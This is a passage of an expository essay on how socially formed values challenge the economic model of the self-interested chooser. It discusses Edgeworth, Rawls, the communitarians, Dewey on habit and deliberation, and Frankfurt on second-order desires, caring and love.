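# Socially Formed Values and the Critique of the Self-Interested Chooser

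## The self-interested chooser and what it means to call values social

Much of economics, and a good deal of political philosophy, uses a simple model of a person who already has preferences, surveys the options, and takes whichever one will leave him or her best off. This person can be called the self-interested chooser. Economists who use the model seldom ask where the preferences came from, and usually leave that question to psychologists and sociologists.

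Four twentieth-century accounts each reject part of the model. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, traced desires to habits that people form in response to one another. Harry Frankfurt, a philosopher of action, described caring as something a person often cannot stop at will. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that people can have good reason to act against their own welfare. Charles Taylor, Michael Sandel and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that language, attachments and shared practices partly make people who they are. These last three are called communitarians, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* entry notes that the label came mostly from their critics.

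The four accounts are not one doctrine. Frankfurt says little about society, and Sen rejects the communitarian idea that people simply discover their identities. The word "social" obscures many of these differences because people use it for at least three different claims about values. The idea of the self-interested chooser also combines at least four claims about persons. Separating these claims requires a little formal apparatus.

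### Orderings, utility and revealed preference

Ana has a free Saturday and three options: visit her aunt in hospital, go to a concert, or stay at home. A preference ordering is a ranking of such options from better to worse for one person. It must be complete, meaning that for every pair of options, Ana ranks one at least as high as the other (ties are fine). It must also be transitive, meaning that if she ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, she also ranks x at least as high as z. Suppose she ranks the visit first, the concert second and home last.

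A utility function assigns a number to each option so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when Ana ranks x at least as high as y. Only the order matters, so 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 900, 2 and −40. The first set doesn't mean that Ana wants the visit three times as much as she wants to stay at home.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, explains Sen's view that people cannot rank the options in some conflicts of value, however long they think about them. If Ana cannot compare the visit with the concert, but prefers both to staying at home, then neither is her best option. Each is still "maximal", meaning that no available option is better, and she can sensibly pick either.

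So far, choice has followed from preference. Revealed preference theory instead infers preferences from observed choices. If Ana visits her aunt when she could have gone to the concert, the theorist infers that she prefers the visit. The weak axiom of revealed preference then rules out her choosing the concert on another occasion when the visit is also available. If she does, the theorist has to conclude either that she is inconsistent or that her preferences have changed.

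The theory of the self-interested chooser is hard to test in practice. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) points out that people like variety, so a single choice may be the wrong thing to test, and that tastes can change between one choice and the next. He guessed that a poll of economists would find some who believed no evidence could refute the theory, some who believed evidence could but so far had not, and some who believed the theory was plainly false.

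A list of Ana's choices also leaves out her reasons. She may visit her aunt because she enjoys her company, because she hopes to inherit, or because she promised to, even though she dreads hospitals. The ordering and the numbers are the same in each case. As Sen puts it, a consistent person will appear to maximize utility whether he is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". He calls this "definitional egoism". The theorist has defined "utility" so that any consistent chooser maximizes it, so a reader who takes this to mean that people are selfish has misunderstood the claim.

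### Edgeworth's first principle

Utility used to mean something more substantial. For the economist F. Y. Edgeworth, writing in 1881, it meant pleasure, which he hoped science might one day measure. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He imagined a "hedonimeter" that would plot a person's pleasure over time as a curve, with the area under it giving the quantity of happiness. Edgeworth had this idea of utility in mind when he laid down, in *Mathematical Psychics*, his "first principle of Economics", that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest."

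With utility understood as pleasure, that sentence is a factual claim about motives, and it could be false. Edgeworth himself thought that it mostly was. He described the typical man of his century as "for the most part an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", someone for whom a neighbour's happiness counts for more than nothing and less than his own. In modern notation, such a person maximizes

U = P(self) + λ₁P(neighbour 1) + λ₂P(neighbour 2) + …

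where each P is somebody's pleasure and each λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Set every λ to 0 and the result is a pure egoist; set every λ to 1 and it is a pure utilitarian. Edgeworth expected the fractions to shrink with what he called social distance.

Sen gives two reasons why Edgeworth built a theory on the principle of self-interest, which he did not believe. First, Edgeworth applied it only to what he called war and contract, where he thought self-interest really did outweigh other motives. Second, he was taking part in an old debate about how far selfish behaviour brings about the general good, a question that can only be answered by assuming selfish agents. Within his model, he showed that egoists trading in a competitive market end up in a position that no group of them could improve on by trading among themselves. The correctness of that result does not depend on whether real people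 are egoists.

This seems a fair defence of Edgeworth, but a poor one of anyone who applies the assumption to families, voting or work. Sen adds that Edgeworth, having shown that people do not weigh everyone's happiness equally, wrongly treated egoism as the only alternative. Families, friends, neighbourhoods and classes lie between the individual and all of humanity, and much of what people ordinarily call their values concerns these groups.

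### Four claims in one model

Edgeworth's principle is only one of the things that people have in mind when they attack "economic man". The model, as its critics describe it, contains four claims:

- People act for their own welfare.
- Their preferences are given before social life gets to work on them.
- One ordering can describe a person's welfare, choices and moral judgments alike.
- The self stands apart from its ends and selects them.

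None of these entails any of the others, which is easiest to see from invented people.

The claim about welfare is true of a courtier who craves the king's notice and acts only for his own gratification. But the other three claims are false of him if his upbringing at court taught him that craving, he has never been able to step back from it, and he sometimes admits that he ought to be feeding the poor instead.

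Suppose a woman is born with a tenderness for children that she would have had in any society. She ruins her health looking after other people's children, against her own judgment of what she owes her family, and she cannot make herself stop. Her preference is given in the required sense, but the other claims about the self-interested chooser are not true of her.

A monk who entered the monastery as a small boy might rank things in the same order whether the question is what is good for him, what he will do, or what is right. He is unusual in that a single ordering describes him perfectly well. Yet the monastery formed that ordering, he cannot picture himself without it, and he prays for God's sake even if prayer also does him good. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Sen objects to the single ordering, saying that someone with no use for distinctions between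 these three questions "must be a bit of a fool".

The remaining idea is of a self that stands apart from its aims. A woman who examines each of her aims and keeps only those she endorses can still accept that her schooling gave her the aims she started with. She can also work for strangers at her own expense and distinguish what would benefit her from what she ought to do.

So an argument may succeed against one claim without affecting the others. An experiment in which people give money to strangers counts against Edgeworth's principle, provided that the giving is not a roundabout way of pleasing themselves, but it does not show whether the givers chose their ends or absorbed them.

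### Rawls's original position

The communitarians were responding to the liberal theory in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles should govern a society's basic institutions, the ones that assign rights and duties and divide up the benefits of cooperation. His answer was the principles that free and rational people would agree to in a hypothetical situation, the original position. There, a "veil of ignorance" keeps them from knowing their class, talents, psychological quirks or idea of a good life, so they cannot tailor the principles to suit themselves. A rich man who does not know he is rich, for example, has no motive to propose that taxes for welfare are unjust. They do know that they will want "primary goods", such as liberties and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life, and each tries to secure as much of these as possible. Rawls argues that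 they would choose equal basic liberties and allow economic inequalities only where these also benefit the worst off.

Rawls uses the parties in the original position as a device for choosing principles, not as an account of human psychology. They resemble self-interested choosers because they take no interest in one another's interests and are rational in the sense used in economics, picking the most effective means to given ends. In the revised edition of the book, Rawls (1999) calls them "theoretically defined individuals" and warns readers not to confuse their motives with those of people who live in a just society. The veil of ignorance makes benevolence unnecessary, since a party who might turn out to be anybody must take everybody's good into account. A real person enters the original position by arguing under its restrictions, for instance by refusing to use their own wealth as a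 reason.

Rawls is more open to criticism for treating the self as separate from its ends than for thinking people are egoists, which he does not. He writes that free persons see themselves as able to revise their final ends, and as not inevitably bound to any particular set of them. Sandel objects that some attachments are part of the person who would do the revising.

### Three things "social" can mean

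A young army officer in 1820 cares about honour. If another officer insults him in public, he will challenge the man to a duel, and he would be ashamed not to. In what sense is this value social?

The causal claim is that society produced the man's desire. His father told duelling stories at dinner, and he joined a regiment that shunned a man for letting an insult pass. If Quakers had brought him up, he would probably want something else. Evidence for this kind of claim comes from history and psychology, and in principle from comparing people with different upbringings.

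On the constitutive claim, the value could not exist, or even be stated, without social practices. Two men firing pistols in a field are fighting a duel only if there are rules about what counts as an insult, who may issue a challenge and what the seconds do. Without such rules, a man could want to shoot someone but could not want to fight a duel. The causal claim is weaker, since it is only that the value has a social cause. A child can pick up a fear of dogs from a nervous parent, but a hermit who had been bitten could have the same fear.

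The justificatory claim is that a value's social standing gives it authority, so the officer has good reason to obey the code because the regiment holds to it.

A critic of duelling can accept both the causal and the constitutive accounts of an officer's concern for honour and still hold that he has no good reason to shoot anybody. Explaining why he cares about honour doesn't settle whether an insult is worth a life. Nor does honour's social origin discredit it. Children learn from teachers that seven eights are fifty-six, but being taught this is neither evidence against it nor what makes it true. Dismissing honour as mere conditioning is therefore much the same mistake as defending it as "our way". Custom can also give people reasons to act without having shaped what they want. A visitor at a foreign funeral, for example, may have reason to cover her head.

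Writers on the subject often run these claims together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its account of communitarianism by stating that communities "shape, and ought to shape, our moral and political judgments", which joins a claim about cause to a claim about authority. The entry later separates claims about the social nature of the self from claims about the value of community. Even the second kind falls short of the justificatory claim, since a person can treasure community life and deny that a community's approval makes a practice right. The justificatory claim can lead to unappealing conclusions. Michael Walzer, another of Rawls's critics, suggested that the Indian caste system might be just by its own standards, an example that the entry says inspired few readers.

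Rawls accepts the causal claim, writing that institutions shape the aims and moral sentiments of the citizens who grow up under them. But he denies that existing wants settle what is just. Even if people had a very strong desire to dominate and to submit, that would not be an argument for autocracy. Rawls and the communitarians both think that society forms people, so their dispute cannot be about whether it does.

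### Where the four accounts stand

Dewey claims that social life shapes people's values, and he rejects the idea that their preferences are given before it. He distinguishes valuing, which is holding something dear, from appraisal, which is judging whether it deserves to be held dear. A custom that people cherish can fail on appraisal, so he does not treat a value's social origin as proof of its authority.

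Frankfurt argues that what a person cannot help caring about partly determines who that person is, wherever the caring came from. This constitutive claim is about the will, and he makes none of the three claims about society. His claim counts against the idea of a self that stands apart and selects its ends, and it would do so equally if all caring were inborn.

The communitarians make constitutive claims. Taylor's is about the language in which people judge their desires worthy or unworthy, Sandel's is about the attachments that make up a particular self, and MacIntyre's is about practices whose goods people can obtain only by taking part. MacIntyre comes closest to the justificatory claim, because he thinks moral reasoning has to start from a person's roles and traditions.

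Sen writes mostly about self-interest and the single ordering, and he makes only a modest claim about society. In the abstract of *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, he writes that by living in a society one develops "possible reasons" for considering other people's goals. A possible reason is weaker than a binding one. The person still has to examine it, and for Sen belonging to a group is no substitute for doing so.

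## Dewey on how habit and other people's responses form desires

A newborn baby has no preference ordering. She cries when she is hungry, but John Dewey held that she does not yet want anything, because wanting something takes at least a rough idea of it. He thought a theory of choice should explain how she becomes an adult who can weigh a concert against a hospital visit. In his account, she starts with aimless impulses, and other people's responses shape these into habits. When a habit stops working, she has to deliberate, and deliberating can give her a new desire.

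Dewey (1859–1952) set out most of this in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). He developed it in the 1932 edition of *Ethics*, a textbook he wrote with James Tufts, and in *Theory of Valuation* (1939).

### Impulse and response

For Dewey, an impulse is a purposeless tendency to move towards some things and away from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* entry gives the examples of a baby turning her eyes to a face, grasping whatever is in reach and spitting out bitter food. She gets milk by sucking at the breast, but she doesn't suck in order to get it. Stretching and fidgeting are impulses too, though they aren't directed at anything.

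Dewey had two reasons for starting with impulses and not with desires. First, desire-based psychology assumes that people are normally at rest, act when they notice that something is missing, and stop once they get it. But small children keep moving even when they achieve nothing by it. Second, a desire is partly defined by its aim, whereas an impulse can acquire many different aims. The energy that sends a child running round the kitchen could go into dancing, football or carrying plates for her grandmother, depending on what the adults around her encourage.

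In *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey uses the example of a crying infant to explain how an impulse acquires an aim. At first, a hungry baby cries for no purpose. Somebody feeds her, and the hunger stops. She notices the connection, and the next time she is hungry she cries in order to be fed. She now has her first desire, because she has what Dewey calls an end in view, a result that she foresees and that guides what she does.

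A child's desires depend on how other people respond to her crying. If her parents give her whatever she cries for, she comes to want more and more things, regardless of what anyone else wants. If they respond to only some cries, she learns when crying is worth the trouble and comes to want things that fit better with what other people want.

A defender of the self-interested chooser could say that the baby always wanted relief from hunger and has only learned a means of getting it. That fits the first few feedings, but it is less convincing once she cries for company or for her brother's toy, since neither relieves hunger. Dewey's account is a plausible reconstruction that he did not test by experiment. It depends on other people's responses changing what a child wants as well as how she gets it, and later researchers have been able to test this by studying children's surroundings.

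Dewey writes in *Human Nature and Conduct* that a human infant's anger, unlike a tiger's, which serves attack and defence, is "as meaningless as a gust of wind on a mudpuddle" until other people respond to it. Depending on how they treat her, it may become sulking, irritation, a wish for revenge or blazing indignation. This is partly a causal claim that upbringing affects which kind of anger a person tends to feel. But Dewey also says that the outburst gets its meaning from dealings with others. This is close to a constitutive claim, since it implies that a creature that had never dealt with anyone could hardly be indignant, even if it thrashed about.

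### Hunger, taste and custom

For Dewey, a habit is a socially shaped disposition to respond to situations in a certain way. The term includes honesty, a taste for opera and a carpenter's skill, as well as nail-biting. Customs are habits that a group shares and passes on to its children.

Dewey's clearest example is food. A child who has just started on solids will eat almost anything, but every society counts only some edible things as food. It keeps some dishes for birthdays or guests and leaves others to the animals. Her hunger gradually becomes a taste for particular foods on particular occasions, and she may feel sick at the thought of eating something taboo. The taboo may have begun when a disaster followed a meal and people concluded that the gods were angry. The food can still disgust her even if everyone has forgotten this origin.

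She would rather stay hungry than eat the forbidden food, even though it would relieve her hunger, so the reply that she has only learned a means of relieving it fails here.

Dewey compares habits to breathing, which takes air as well as lungs. Honesty takes other people as well as an honest person, since somebody has to ask the questions, believe the answers and object to the lies. Even leaving a man alone is a way of responding to him. Dewey concludes in *Human Nature and Conduct* that conduct "is social, whether bad or good." He means this as a description of how people act, not as praise, so cruelty is as social as kindness on his account.

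Dewey also uses habit to explain some of what other theories attribute to the will. For him, a gambler's habit is part of who he is, even if he protests that he never decided to become a gambler, and the same is true of all habits. They are "demands for certain kinds of activity", he writes in *Human Nature and Conduct*, and together they make up the self and form its effective desires. He therefore called it magical thinking to suppose that a person can change a habit by willpower alone. The gambler would do better to change his route home, or the friends he spends his evenings with.

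Dewey thought that customs form personal habits far more often than personal habits form customs. As a rough measure of the difference, he notes in *Human Nature and Conduct* that a family may use a few of its small child's invented words for a while, but the child learns far more words from the family.

Dewey also argued from the variety of cultures. He thought that human sacrifice in Peru and the tenderness of St Francis grew out of practically the same stock of instincts, so instincts cannot explain the difference between them. The reasoning is sound if the premise is true, but it applies only to differences between whole groups. Two sisters raised in the same home can want very different things, and Dewey's argument leaves open how much of that difference is inborn.

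### When a habit fails

Most of the time people act from habit without thinking, which leaves their attention free for other things. They start to think when a habit is blocked. This can happen when the usual means are missing, when circumstances have changed so that the old response now causes trouble, or when people with different customs have to live together.

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey describes what happens next as "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination) of various competing possible lines of action." Suppose that Ana, with her free Saturday, cannot decide between visiting her aunt in hospital and going to the concert. She pictures the ward, and her old dread of hospitals returns. Then she pictures herself at the concert, unable to listen because she keeps thinking of her aunt. The dread and guilt she feels at these imagined scenes are real, and they push her one way or the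 other. It may then occur to her to record the concert from the radio and play it at her aunt's bedside, which was part of neither original plan but partly satisfies both desires. Dewey says that people choose when they imagine a way forward that meets no further obstacle.

On this view, people who deliberate have too many preferences, and these conflict. Dewey had made the same point about school subjects in *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), where he says that having to choose "establishes an order of preference". In the standard theory, the choice follows from an ordering the person already has, but Dewey thinks people often have an ordering only after deliberating.

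Dewey distinguishes reasonable choices from unreasonable ones without setting reason against desire. A choice is reasonable when it takes account of all the competing tendencies, usually by changing them a little, and unreasonable when one object fills the imagination and crowds out everything else. Someone who feels hatred needs sympathy to check it, and sympathy without caution and respect for other people's freedom becomes meddling. He therefore advises having more passions and getting them to work together.

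Dewey rejected the view, held by the utilitarians of his day, that deliberation is a calculation of future pleasures and pains. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, he argues that people cannot predict these well because what will please them depends on what they are like by then. Their supposed forecasts are mostly present reactions, which reflect their own characters more than the future. A considerate man gives great weight to the prospect of hurting someone because the thought makes him wince now, while a man absorbed in a business scheme hardly notices it.

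Dewey also asks why, if another man's suffering counts as a loss to me, I shouldn't harden myself until it no longer does. Edgeworth's formula weights each neighbour's pleasure by a fraction λ, so when that pleasure is negative, lowering λ raises the total. The formula can't be used to decide whether to become callous, because it takes λ as given, whereas a decent person who asks what sort of man he should be is asking what λ should be.

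### Valuing and appraisal

Valuing, which Dewey also called prizing, is largely behaviour, such as going after a thing, looking after it, or avoiding it. Someone can value a thing without having thought about it. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream is valuing it. If she says "I like ice cream", she is reporting that she values it. She makes an appraisal only when she asks whether she ought to like it or go after it.

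People usually ask this because something has gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a woman who eats ice cream out of habit and discovers that its lactose gives her stomach aches. She could give up ice cream, take pills, or buy a lactose-free kind. She looks into the pills' side effects and tries the lactose-free ice cream. It tastes just as good, so she decides to buy it from now on.

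Her decision rests on the judgment that if she buys the lactose-free kind, certain things will follow and she will value them. If it had tasted of chalk, she would have found out she was wrong by eating it. Dewey thought that all value judgments have this if-then form and that people can test them by acting on them. He also thought that people should hold even the best-confirmed ones provisionally, because circumstances change.

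The woman has also acquired a desire in Dewey's sense, which is closer to a purpose or a plan and combines prizing with appraisal. She used to like ice cream for no particular reason, but now she wants a certain kind and can say why. With enough experience of this sort, a person develops taste, which Dewey defined as liking something for a reason. A novice and a connoisseur may enjoy the same wine equally, but the connoisseur knows what she likes about it and has reason to think she will keep liking it.

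### Means and ends

Dewey thought that people often cannot know how much an end is worth until they know what it will take to reach it and what will follow. He called this the reciprocal determination of means and ends. It differs from the usual view of practical reasoning, in which a person has an end and looks for the best means to it.

A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She could jump it or lay a log across it. The only log long enough is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall would injure her badly. There also seems to be a hungry bear on the other side. Considering how to get across has changed her mind, and she no longer much wants to go to the lake.

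People can also come to prize what they first wanted only as a means. A carpenter may admire a well-balanced hammer for its own sake. In *Educational Values*, Dewey says that pupils should at some point enjoy arithmetic in this way, because those who never have will use it less well as a tool later.

Dewey sometimes overstates this. A man travelling to his father's funeral may go by train or by bus, and his choice has no bearing on why he is going. Some means leave the end unchanged, so the distinction between means and ends still holds despite his criticism. But he does show that it is foolish to settle on an end before looking at the means, especially when pursuing it takes up much of one's life.

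An economist could agree and say that the woman already had a ranking of complete outcomes, such as *lake with a safe crossing*, *home*, and *lake with a broken leg*, and only learned which of them were available. The ditch example counts against a theory that treats getting to the lake as a fixed end, but not against one in which she already had the full ranking. So Dewey needs a case in which the person has no such ranking until he deliberates.

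### Buying a suit for an interview

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this part of Dewey's theory with a man who needs a new suit. He usually cares most about price, then durability, and little about style. But he will wear this suit to interviews for a job that pays far more than his current one.

We can show the structure with invented numbers by scoring two suits from 0 to 10 on each quality and multiplying each score by the weight he gives that quality.

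| | Cheapness | Durability | Style | Total with usual weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Total with interview weights (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain suit | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Stylish suit | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4.8 | 7.4 |

The man buys the plain suit if he uses his usual weights and the stylish one if he uses the other set. Once he has the weights, the choice is simple arithmetic. Dewey argues that the man spends most of his deliberation settling the weights, and that he can't rely on his old ones because he formed them while buying clothes for other purposes.

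He may decide that he has to impress the interviewers, and so give style more weight than price. He may expect to wear the suit only until he gets the job, so it hardly matters how long it lasts. Or he may expect to care more about style once he is better paid, and buy the suit he will still like then.

The economist has a good answer to the first two. The man has always wanted a well-paid job and money to spend, and style is now a better means to these than it used to be. Only the weights derived from these deeper preferences have changed.

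The third line of thought is harder to treat in this way. He knows that his tastes will change, and he has to decide whether to satisfy his present tastes or the ones he expects to have later. A ranking that records only his present tastes does not settle that. Deliberating may also change his tastes directly. After an afternoon thinking about lapels, he may find that he likes a well-cut jacket for its own sake. Economists have since built models in which preferences change, but a fixed ordering leaves such changes out.

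Suppose the man bought a plain suit last year when the stylish one was also on the rack. A theorist who sees only the purchases can use the weak axiom of revealed preference to infer that the man's preferences have changed. That may be right, but it doesn't explain the change, which the man himself could explain.

Dewey held that habits produce reliable results in a stable environment, so the fixed-preference model should still work well for routine purchases, such as the soap people buy every week. It should do worse when someone is choosing a career or deciding whether to have children, because the person is still working out what weight to give each consideration.

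### Why Dewey does not side with custom

Dewey did not think that other people's role in forming a person's desires gives the community the last word on them. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, he called talk of the priority of society over the individual "nonsensical metaphysics". He granted only the obvious point that some group of people was already there when each baby arrived, which does not make the group right.

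Dewey was scathing about how adults use their advantage over children. Children are docile, by which he meant eager to learn, but adults mistake this for a readiness to obey and use bribes and threats to pass on their own habits. Yet the same openness is a society's best chance of changing its customs, because young people have impulses that custom has not yet channelled. *Human Nature and Conduct* calls impulses the pivots on which the reorganization of activities turns. Adults find their own habits much harder to change, so in that book Dewey placed his hopes for reform mainly in education.

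Dewey thought that habits need not be mechanical. Both a good violinist and one who only gets the notes right rely on habit, but the good violinist's technique is flexible enough to follow what she feels and thinks as she plays. Dewey wanted moral habits to be flexible in the same way, and he complained that people admire innovation in technical matters but expect imitation in moral ones.

In *Individualism Old and New* (1930), Dewey applied these ideas to the United States. Americans still professed the individualism of the pioneers, which had suited a country of farms and small businesses. By 1930, large corporations organized much of their working lives. The old creed no longer described how they lived, and many had lost the stable ties and loyalties that once gave their lives direction. Dewey wanted a new kind of individuality, which he thought would require changes in industry and education.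 He did not want to revive the individualism of the pioneers or see people lose their individuality to the corporation. In *Projekt „nowego indywidualizmu” Johna Deweya* (2022), a study of the book, Katarzyna Kremplewska describes this as an attempted "reconstruction" of individualism.

The proposal rests on the claim that individuality is an achievement. A baby has her own body and impulses, but not yet a settled and distinctive way of responding to things. To develop one, she needs language, skills, and people who notice what she does. A violinist's style is her own even though she could not have formed it without teachers, a repertoire and a violin maker. A society can therefore fail to produce individuals, and Dewey feared that his own was failing.

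Dewey opposed the view that the individual is complete from the start. In *Liberalism and Social Action* (1935), he says that early liberals put the individual before the state both in time and in moral authority, with natural rights that did not depend on social organization. His account of infancy contradicts the claim about time, but it does not transfer moral authority to the state. He makes a similar distinction in *The Individual and the World*, another chapter of *Democracy and Education*. There he says that beliefs change because individual minds revise them, and that philosophers went wrong only when they concluded that such a mind must be complete in itself and cut off from other minds.

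### Does appraisal need a final end?

The man wants the suit so he can get the job, and the job so he can have more money. If every appraisal judges a thing by its consequences, something has to make those consequences good. Critics of Dewey say that the chain must end in something good in itself. Otherwise it either never ends or ends in whatever the man happens to like, in which case reasoning only tells him how to get it.

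Dewey accepted that deliberation has to stop somewhere, at what he called "the brute act of holding something dear." But it can stop at different places on different occasions. While the man is shopping, he takes it for granted that he wants more money. Two years into an exhausting job, he may question that and take it for granted that he wants to see his children. Similarly, I can find out that my watch is slow by checking it against the station clock, even though the station clock may be wrong too. I can check that clock against something else another day, so I never need a perfect clock.

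This is a good answer to the threat of a regress. It shows that people can deliberate sensibly without first settling what the final good is. It does not prove that nothing is good in itself, and someone who thinks that happiness is the only final good can accept everything Dewey says about how people deliberate.

Dewey has more difficulty with attitudes that seem bad whatever they lead to. Suppose a man reads about an earthquake in a distant country and laughs at the victims, who will never know. Dewey says that a character trait is a tendency towards certain results, that pleasure in suffering tends towards cruelty, and that each laugh strengthens the tendency. He adds that decent people hate such laughter at once, without working out its effects, and still endorse their hatred when they reflect on it. Dewey can condemn the man even if he is alone and dies a minute later, because it is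 good to be the kind of person who hates such things. That verdict seems right, but Dewey gives the wrong reason for it, since the laugh was surely wrong because of its attitude to the victims.

### Values already absorbed

Dewey has a weaker reply to the other objection, which is that the test of whether a value "works" relies on values people have already absorbed.

The officer of 1820 has to decide whether to fight a duel. He rehearses a refusal in his mind and cannot bear the thought of the mess falling silent when he walks in. He rehearses the duel and, although he is afraid, can picture himself going through with it. So he fights, kills his opponent, and enjoys his regiment's respect. He predicted that he would value the results, and he does. By the simplest version of Dewey's test, experience has confirmed his judgment.

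Dewey himself supplies the premise for this objection. He says in *Human Nature and Conduct* that a man's view of the consequences mostly reveals his present character. If so, an officer formed by a code of honour will see the consequences as the code presents them, and his regiment will have shaped both his desires and the judgment he uses to assess them.

Dewey replies that the officer has to consider all the consequences, including those for the dead man's children. In the 1932 *Ethics*, he names three sources of evidence about how to act: a person's own considered desires, the claims that other people make on him, and the approval or disapproval of those who observe him. None of these can be reduced to the others, and none automatically outweighs them. Dewey also warns that people with power easily come to think that whatever they want is right, as long as they can enforce it. A large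 part of his case for democracy is that moral insight can come from any part of society, so everyone needs a hearing.

It is a real improvement. The officer might never have thought of the widow, and a Quaker in the next street could tell him that some men refuse to fight and are not ashamed of it. He might come to see that he had described his problem too narrowly, as just how to answer an insult.

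But somebody still has to decide which complaints to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dewey's method does not take them all at face value. Some complaints are unreasonable, and some regrets are only an old habit resisting change. The officer's shame at having refused a duel may be evidence that he did wrong, or it may be left over from his regimental training. Dewey would have him treat each explanation as a hypothesis and test it, but the people who judge the test will have habits too. Dewey also says that the good is what people of foresight and wide sympathies desire. Most readers will agree that sympathy should be wide, but the officer's colonel, who thinks that sympathy ruins soldiers, will not, and he can cite how well the regiment works.

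Dewey could stop the regress with any value that a person can leave unquestioned for the time being. But to answer the officer, he needs a reason to think that revising one's values tends to improve them, and the fact that people can always revise them again is not such a reason. Dewey's critics no doubt learned their own standards from other people too, but a standard's social origin counts neither for nor against it, so pointing this out would not help the officer decide whether to fight.

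## Frankfurt on caring, love and the limits of the will

Dewey wanted the officer of 1820 to look at what his concern for honour does to other people. Harry Frankfurt (1929–2023), an American philosopher who taught at Princeton, was interested in whether such a man, when he loads his pistol, is doing what he really wants to do or giving in to a fear of disgrace that he wishes he could get rid of. Frankfurt thought this depends on how the man's desires fit together now, and that how he came by them hardly matters.

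Frankfurt developed his view over more than thirty years. He started with desires about desires, then added an account of caring, and finally argued that love is the source of the ends people live by.

### Desires about desires

Frankfurt set out the first part of his account in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Watson (1982) reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires and some even seem to deliberate, but only humans want their desires to be different.

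A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would treat them better if he knew what the craving is like. The doctor has a second-order desire, because he wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it and may arrange things so that he can't. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves a person to act the person's will, and he calls wanting a certain desire to be one's will a second-order volition. The doctor lacks a second-order volition, but a man who wants to concentrate on his work and wants that desire to be the one that moves him has one.

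Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. He counts animals, very young children and perhaps some adults as wantons. A wanton can be clever about getting what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires he acts on.

Frankfurt's best-known example is a pair of drug addicts. Both take the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, tries everything he can think of to beat it, and fails each time. The wanton addict may also want both to take the drug and to stay off it, but he has no view about which desire should prevail.

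A theorist who infers preferences from what people take would assign the wanton and the unwilling addict the same ordering, with the drug above abstinence. That describes the wanton well enough, but the unwilling addict also books himself into clinics and flushes his supply down the toilet. A careful economist would count those choices too, but to make sense of them she would need something like a second-order desire, because the man is trying to stop himself from getting what he keeps choosing.

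Frankfurt adds a third addict, who is delighted with his condition and would restore the craving if it began to fade. This man's will is not free, because he would take the drug whether or not he wanted to want it. In Frankfurt's view, he still takes it freely, because he wants to have the desire he acts on. Charles Taylor later took up the idea of second-order desires and argued that people also judge the worth of their desires.

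### Caring and what a person cannot do

In *The importance of what we care about*, Frankfurt (1982) turned from second-order volitions, which can be momentary, to caring, which lasts. Bagley, in *Loving Someone in Particular*, considers two lectures Frankfurt gave at Stanford in 2004 his most refined treatment of the subject.

In the lectures published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes a man who idly wants to flick away a crumb. He is content to act on the desire, so nothing is wrong with the structure of his will, but he would not mind if the desire vanished. Caring about something means wanting to go on wanting it. If Ana cares about her aunt and notices that she has stopped thinking of her, she will consider this a lapse and do something about it, perhaps by ringing the ward. Caring therefore connects a person's conduct over time, whereas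 a free will needs only harmony among her present desires.

Caring also differs from deciding. In a passage that the philosopher Marta Szabat quotes, Frankfurt says that we learn more about a person's will from what he cares about than from what he chooses. A man who decides to care about opera shows what he would like his will to be, but months later he may still not care about it.

Sometimes a person cares about something so strongly that they cannot act against it. Frankfurt's example is Martin Luther, who refused to take back his writings before the imperial assembly at Worms in 1521 and, according to tradition, declared "I can do no other." Luther could have said the words of a recantation, and had excellent reason to, since his life was in danger. But he could not bring himself to do it, and did not wish he could. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity.

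An addict may also be unable to do otherwise, but Frankfurt says that the unwilling addict submits to a force he regards as alien, while a person under volitional necessity is wholeheartedly behind what constrains him. This description clearly fits Luther. It fits less clearly a woman discussed in McKeever (2019), *What Can We Learn About Romantic Love from Harry Frankfurt's Account*, who cannot bring herself to stop loving her husband although he is a serial killer. She thinks she ought to stop, so part of her is not behind the love. Frankfurt admits that people are usually this divided, but to keep his discussion manageable he stipulates that the lovers he describes are not.

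Some volitional necessities belong to almost everyone. David Hume wrote that a man who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. Frankfurt agrees that this preference breaks no rule of logic, but says we would rightly call the man crazy. Even if he decided to spare the world, the fact that he had to think it over would show that something was wrong with him. In the standard model, a rational person ranks every option and saving the world comes out far ahead, whereas Frankfurt thinks there are some options a rational person cannot seriously consider.

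### Four features of love

For Frankfurt, love is a kind of caring. His usual example is a parent's love for a child, though he thinks people can also love a tradition, a group or an ideal. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he says romantic relationships contain too many distracting elements to be good examples.

McKeever lists the four features that Frankfurt considered necessary for love and illustrates them with a couple called Josie and Jason. One is that love is a disinterested concern for the good of the beloved, so if Josie is after Jason's money, she doesn't love him. Another is that love is directed at a particular individual. Josie may like Jason for being funny and politically active, but she would not swap him for his brother Jerry, who is funnier and more active, or even for an exact duplicate of Jason.

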